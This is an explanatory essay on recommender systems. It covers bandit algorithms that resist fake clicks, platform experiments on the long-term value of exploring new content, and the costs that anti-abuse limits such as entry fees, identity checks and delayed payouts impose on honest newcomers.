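The results are much weaker when the shop can make only B checks. Against an attacker with no limit, regret can be of order T·√(K/B) in the worst case. With 1,000 checks for ten products, each product gets 100, which is too few to reliably distinguish click rates that differ by less than about 0.1. The shop could then lose up to about 0.1 clicks per visit. Halving this loss takes four times as many checks. If the products' click rates can be arbitrarily close, the lost reward plus the number of checks is at least of order T^(2/3), or 10,000 for a million visits.

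If the attacker has a limited budget C and must move first, a modified version of BARBAR can combine checked and unchecked rewards. With B checks and K arms, it checks the rewards from each arm's first B/K trials. If an arm's unchecked average later strays too far from its checked average, the algorithm resets the unchecked average to the nearest edge of the plausible range. Over T rounds, regret is at most K times the smaller of C and T/√(B/K), leaving out constants, logarithms and the regret expected without an attack. This bound grows with the attacker's budget only up to a limit, which is lower when there are more checks.

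This ceiling would not help the example shop much. It falls below the greatest possible loss only when the shop makes more than 100,000 checks, about eight times as many as it needs to find the best product outright. The result may be more useful with only two or three options. If the algorithm knows C, a similar method works against an attacker who moves second. Rangi and colleagues left open whether limited checks can help as much when C is unknown.

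### Tests on platform data

Ghaffari and colleagues compared robust algorithms using real ratings and simulated users. They took 529 restaurants from a Yelp search for pizza in Philadelphia, 500 films from MovieLens and 500 artists from LastFM, and converted their ratings into click rates. The algorithms recommended ten items at a time over 40,000 rounds. The simulated users read each list from the top and clicked on the first item they liked. The researchers reversed every observed response in the opening rounds, up to 25% of the total.

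Their own algorithm replaces the ordinary average with an estimate based on medians. It divides an item's clicks and non-clicks into random groups, records which response is more common in each group, and works out which click rate would produce those results. A few fake clicks rarely change the majority in a group. The algorithm had the lowest regret on Yelp and MovieLens when 5% to 25% of rounds were corrupted, and on LastFM when 5% to 15% were. It was also among the best without corruption.

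Some of the other robust methods did poorly. One that drops arms similarly to the layered algorithm was the worst without corruption, although it narrowly won on LastFM at 20% corruption and above. A version of BARBAR for ranked lists lost to an ordinary UCB method in several settings, probably because it updates its choices only at the end of each epoch. When the false feedback stopped mid-epoch, it kept exploring until the epoch ended.

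The theory can't explain the new method's success at these levels of corruption, because its guarantee includes a loss of order K·C. With K = 529 restaurants and C = 2,000 corrupted rounds, that is about a million, far more than the experiment's 40,000 rounds. The attack was also crude. It reversed all responses instead of promoting a particular restaurant, and it happened only at the start.

*Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2025) includes real clicks from the search engine Yandex, but the researchers also added the corruption themselves. *Online Corrupted User Detection and Regret Minimization* (2023) comes closer to real manipulation. It uses Yelp data that identify which users were corrupted, and Amazon data in which the researchers labelled users as corrupted if other people found less than 20% of their reviews helpful. On Amazon, the detector gave a corrupted user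 a higher suspicion score than a normal one about 84% of the time. However, an unhelpful reviewer may be honest, so this result doesn't show how well the detector would find people who are paid to deceive.

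## What it costs to explore less

Corruption-tolerant algorithms can't stop a seller who relists an old item to get another new-item boost, because the resulting clicks are genuine. The simplest response is to make the boost smaller. To judge whether this is worthwhile, a platform needs to know how much it gains from exploring, which ordinary experiments measure poorly.

### Why ordinary tests miss the benefit

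In an ordinary A/B test, a platform randomly divides its users into two groups, changes the recommender for one group and compares their behaviour. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains why exploration often looks useless or harmful in such tests. Users in the exploring group immediately see more videos that may not suit them. When their reactions reveal a good video, the system can recommend it to both groups, because they share a catalogue. Comparing the groups therefore captures the drawbacks of exploration but misses much of the benefit.

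Su and colleagues, who worked on a short-video platform with billions of users, divided both the users and the videos into groups. Each group of users could see only its own share of the catalogue, so discoveries in one group couldn't help the other. The shares of users and videos have to match, for example 5% of each, because 5% of users trying out the whole catalogue would hardly change which videos became known.

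One group's recommender didn't deliberately explore, while the other's reserved some places for videos that were new or had few positive interactions, such as likes. A video lost access to these places once it reached a set number of positive interactions. Su and colleagues counted only the interactions after that point, so a video couldn't score well just because it had appeared in the reserved places.

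| Positive interactions after the boost | Period | Increase in the number of such videos |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | 7 days | 119% |
| More than 1,000 | 7 days | 59% |
| More than 10,000 | 3 months | 48% |
| More than 1 million | 3 months | 51% |
| More than 10 million | 3 months | 54% |

Exploration therefore found future hits as well as videos with modest audiences. The gap between the groups' seven-day counts also grew over time, because creators in the exploring group made more videos that later found an audience.

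Su and colleagues hid a random part of the catalogue from some users for four weeks to connect the size of this pool to long-term use. The number of satisfied daily users, as predicted by a model of survey answers, fell significantly. The loss was roughly proportional to the reduction in the pool and grew during the experiment. This is only indirect evidence for exploration, because the randomly hidden videos included established favourites, whereas a platform that explores less loses videos it has not yet discovered. Su and colleagues also warn that the benefit of a larger pool may level off.

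Two other tests give more direct evidence. In a six-week A/B test, a recommender based on Thompson sampling increased the number of satisfied daily users, even though the groups shared a catalogue. The other test compared two ranking models that ran without exploration, one trained on data from an exploring recommender and the other on data from the usual one. Users were more satisfied with the first model, and its lead was still growing after three months. A platform that cuts exploration may therefore end up with a worse model as well as a smaller pool of known videos.

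### What a smaller catalogue does

Dividing the catalogue solves one measurement problem but creates another. *The Price of Isolation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at Snap in which two equally large groups of viewers had the same recommender, but one group could see posts from 70% of creators and the other from only 10%. The second group spent 12.3% less time viewing new and little-known posts and watched 19.0% fewer of them to the end.

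Most of this loss cancels out when both groups in a test have equally small catalogues. But the test still measures exploration under worse conditions than those on the full platform, so the percentages in the table above may not apply exactly to the full platform.

Shen and colleagues also hid a random 10% of the whole catalogue from some viewers. Total viewing time fell by 1.2%, with a margin of error of 0.7 percentage points. Hiding 5% had no detectable effect. The loss is small because a recommender picks the best matches it can find, and the best of 90 candidates is usually nearly as good as the best of 100.

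It might seem that this loss would disappear on a very large platform, but that depends on how common exceptional matches are. If match quality has a heavy upper tail, meaning that a larger catalogue keeps turning up much better matches, then keeping a share p of the catalogue reduces engagement by about

1 − p^(1/α),

whatever the catalogue's size. A smaller α means a heavier tail. With α at 14.9, the value Shen and colleagues estimated for viewing time, losing a tenth of the catalogue costs 0.7% and losing half costs 4.5%. Their data can't establish that the tail really has this shape. With a thinner tail, the loss would shrink as the catalogue grew, though possibly very slowly.

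When Snap limited a group of creators to 10% of viewers instead of 70%, viewing time for their new and little-known posts fell by 32.1%, and the creators submitted 2.4% fewer posts. A smaller boost could therefore make new work harder to find and slightly reduce its supply.

### Some exploration is easier to give up

Pinterest, where users save images and products called Pins, measures the value of new content differently. In *PinEqualizer*, Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues (2026) considered dividing the catalogue too expensive across the site's search and recommendation pages. Instead, they restricted one group of users to content created before the experiment began. Other users could also see newer content, but the researchers removed an equal amount of content at random from their catalogue to keep the two catalogues the same size.

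In 2025, access to new content increased shopping sessions on Pinterest by 18.5%, about five times the gain for other sessions in North America. The overall gain from new content was 24% larger in North America than in 2024, and 49% larger elsewhere. Since 2024, Pinterest's changes helped raise the number of times it showed new content by 350%. New content is therefore valuable, but Pinterest would not lose the whole gain by exploring less, since some new items would succeed without help. The gain may also have grown between years for other reasons, such as better uploads.

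Better predictions can partly replace a boost. In another Pinterest experiment, *Warmer for Less* (2025), three changes to the ranking model raised clicks and saves on Pins less than 28 days old by more than 9% each, while total saves did not change significantly. A podcast recommender described in *Impatient Bandits* (2025) used early signs of listeners' long-term interest instead of waiting for the final outcome. It recommended recent shows as often as before but chose much better ones. Creators can exploit such predictions too if they can manipulate the model's inputs, which is why the defence described earlier scores new videos mainly by their frames.

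The type of boost matters too. Ranganathan and colleagues tested boosting every release from the past seven days on the YouTube Music homepage. New releases appeared more often at first, but within days other parts of the recommender reacted to the lack of clicks and cancelled the increase. Over two weeks, engagement with new releases did not change significantly, and engagement with the whole homepage fell by 0.28%.

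Boosting songs the model was uncertain about raised engagement with releases up to a day old by 7.75%, but did not significantly change engagement on the homepage as a whole. It also reduced the variety of artists by about 1%. However, training the model to estimate its uncertainty raised engagement with these releases by 5.32% even when the ranking ignored the estimate, so the boost may explain only a small part of the gain. This suggests that, to prevent abuse, platforms could drop boosts based only on dates, which Etsy sellers could trigger by renewing a listing, without reducing discovery much.

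Two weeks may be too short to see the full effect on use. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a review of industry practice, reports that changes to social media rankings take about a month to reach half their eventual effect on daily users. If the part of the effect still to come shrinks at a constant rate, a two-week test captures about 29% of the eventual effect. The four-week experiment on the video platform would capture about half.

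More use is also not always good for users. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a short-video platform's campaign of sleep reminders, meant to reduce late-night viewing. Late-night engagement instead rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and the effects lasted for weeks after the experiment. The campaign exposed users to content they liked more than the recommender had predicted, and the recommender adjusted its recommendations to match. This exploration improved the system's predictions of what people would watch, but people who wanted to sleep were probably worse off. A fall in use after a platform cuts exploration could therefore overstate the harm to its users.

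### An illustrative break-even calculation

Suppose a marketplace gives each new listing 500 extra views, each worth $0.002 to the seller, and charges $0.20 to relist an item. The extra views are worth $1.00, so a seller who relists an item just to get them gains $0.80. If the marketplace gives only 100 extra views, they are worth $0.20, and the seller gains nothing by relisting.

The shop also learns much less from the smaller boost. If 2% of viewers click on an item, the standard error of its measured click rate after n views is √(0.02 × 0.98 / n). That is 0.6 percentage points for 500 views and 1.4 for 100, which is too coarse to tell a 2% click rate from a 3% one. If the shop compares an item with a 2% click rate to one with a 3% rate, the better item has the higher measured rate about 84% of the time after 500 views each, and about 67% of the time after 100, counting half of all ties.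 Even 500 views are only a rough first test, since the expected difference doesn't reach two standard errors until each item has nearly 2,000 views.

Fake clicks also become more effective with less exploration because, as in the bandit attacks, the attacker has less genuine evidence to outweigh. To make an item with a 2% click rate look like one with a 4% rate, a seller needs about ten extra clicks with a boost of 500 views, but only two with a boost of 100.

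The shop could instead keep the 500 views and raise the fee to $1.00. In general, relisting stops being profitable when the number of boosted views is no more than the fee divided by the value of a view. Halving the standard error therefore requires four times the fee:

| Fee per listing | Largest boost with no profit from relisting | Standard error at a 2% click rate | Fees for 50 listings |
|---|---|---|---|
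| $0.20 | 100 views | 1.4 points | $10 |
| $0.50 | 250 views | 0.9 points | $25 |
| $1.00 | 500 views | 0.6 points | $50 |
| $4.00 | 2,000 views | 0.3 points | $200 |

If the shop raises the fee only for relisting, honest newcomers pay nothing extra for their first listings. But the shop then has to recognize old items that sellers delete and list as new. If it can't, it has to charge the higher fee for every listing, and a newcomer with 50 products pays $50 instead of $10.

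A flat fee also favors sellers to whom a view is worth more, which has little to do with honesty. An abuser whose views are worth $0.004 each still makes $1.00 from each relisting after paying the $1.00 fee. A newcomer whose views are worth $0.001 each loses $0.50 on each listing unless the trial leads to later sales.

The shop could also end poor trials early. Pinterest stops exploring an item when the upper confidence bound on its engagement rate falls below a threshold. In a simple version of this rule, the shop would show each item 100 times and give it the other 400 views only if someone clicks. An abuser's item with a click rate of 0.2% would then get about 173 views on average. If each view still earns $0.002, for instance from advertising, the abuser would make about $0.15 by relisting at the original fee, instead of $0.80. But the shop would also wrongly drop 13% of items with a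 2% click rate and 5% of those with a 3% rate. The rule doesn't stop an old item that still attracts clicks, and an abuser can get past it with one fake click.

### Which newcomers pay for each limit

Every limit on abuse makes it harder for some honest newcomers to get a fair trial.

| Limit | Abuse it stops or reduces | Honest newcomers it hurts |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller boosts | Relisting or copying items for cheap views | Sellers of good items that have an unlucky start |
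| Entry fees | Mass listing and disposable accounts | People with little money or many cheap products |
| Identity checks | Fake users and banned sellers who return | People who lack the required documents or need anonymity |
| One boost per seller | Copies of the same product | Sellers with several different products |
| Boosts only for established accounts | Quick profits from new accounts | All first-time sellers |
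| Delayed payout | Low-quality items that earn money only during the boost | Creators who need early income |

The limits on newcomers all address the same problem, that a cheat can discard a bad reputation by opening a new account. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models this as a game in which strangers meet in pairs and can cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets anything. When people can't change their names, everyone can trust newcomers, because others can punish a cheat in the next round. When new names are free, a cheat can escape that punishment by returning as a newcomer.

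Newcomers then have to accept worse treatment until they have built a reputation. Friedman and Resnick prove that if a small share of moves are mistakes, no stable arrangement in a large population can achieve much more cooperation than this one. Restricting boosts to established accounts is a version of the same rule, but it defeats the boost's purpose, since an account with no exposure has little chance to become established. In a milder version, Pinterest chooses which new items to explore partly by how well the provider's earlier content performed, and also requires a variety of providers.

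An entry fee lets newcomers be trusted immediately but keeps out those who expect to gain little from joining. For this reason, *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) rejects fees and proposes that existing members vouch for new ones. A member who vouches for someone puts some of their own reputation at risk for a set period, and can vouch for only a few people each year. Relying on members alone would hurt capable newcomers who don't know any, so an institution can also vouch for them, or they can earn full membership by having others recognize their work.

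Identity checks offer less protection when they are cheap to pass. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, published in December 2025, tracks what sellers of fake accounts charge to get past text-message verification. The average price over a year was $0.26 in the US, $0.10 in the UK and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buying one requires photo identification. Verification for Amazon averaged $0.12 worldwide. These services don't always work, and attempts to verify fake US Facebook accounts succeeded 21% of the time with one large provider and more than 90% with another.

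In the break-even example, a rule of one boost per seller would force the abuser to buy a new account for each relisting. At the US price for an account, the profit would fall from $0.80 to $0.54. At the Japanese price, the abuser would lose money, but only if the shop doesn't accept accounts registered in cheaper countries. Phone verification alone is therefore too weak to enforce the rule.

Friedman and Resnick propose a stronger check that still protects anonymity. A trusted organization would give each person one certificate per site, with no link to their real name, and would never replace it, so someone banned from the site couldn't return under a new name. The organization would still have to confirm that each applicant is a different person, which would exclude people who can't prove it.

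Limiting each seller to one boost hurts honest sellers more when they have many products. If a newcomer has to divide 500 views among 20 different items, each item gets 25, and the standard error of a 2% click rate rises to 2.8 percentage points. The shop could instead allow one boost per distinct product, but it would need to tell different products from trivial variations of the same one.

A platform can keep the full trial if it delays payouts. Suppose the platform pays the $0.002 per view in the example, but only after an item passes its trial. An abuser whose item has a 5% chance of passing would expect to earn $0.05 from the boost, for a net loss of $0.15 after the fee. The rule wouldn't stop sellers who profit from the views in other ways, such as by sending viewers to another website.

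According to Nguyen, a single prize for passing the trial can also encourage quality at lower cost than a payment for each click. A payment for each trial view gives creators no reason to improve their work, because they receive it whatever viewers think. In the earlier example, where a video with a 6% click rate gets 50 showings and needs five clicks to pass, a prize has about a third of the expected cost of per-click payments that give the same extra incentive. The advantage disappears if almost everyone passes or almost no one does, so Nguyen suggests a pass rate of roughly 30% to 70%.

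A larger reward for passing also makes fake clicks more attractive. If a creator has a one in ten chance of faking a pass, the 6% video's chance of passing rises from 18% to 26%. The platform would have to verify some of the clicks or sales before paying, which would make honest creators wait longer for their money.
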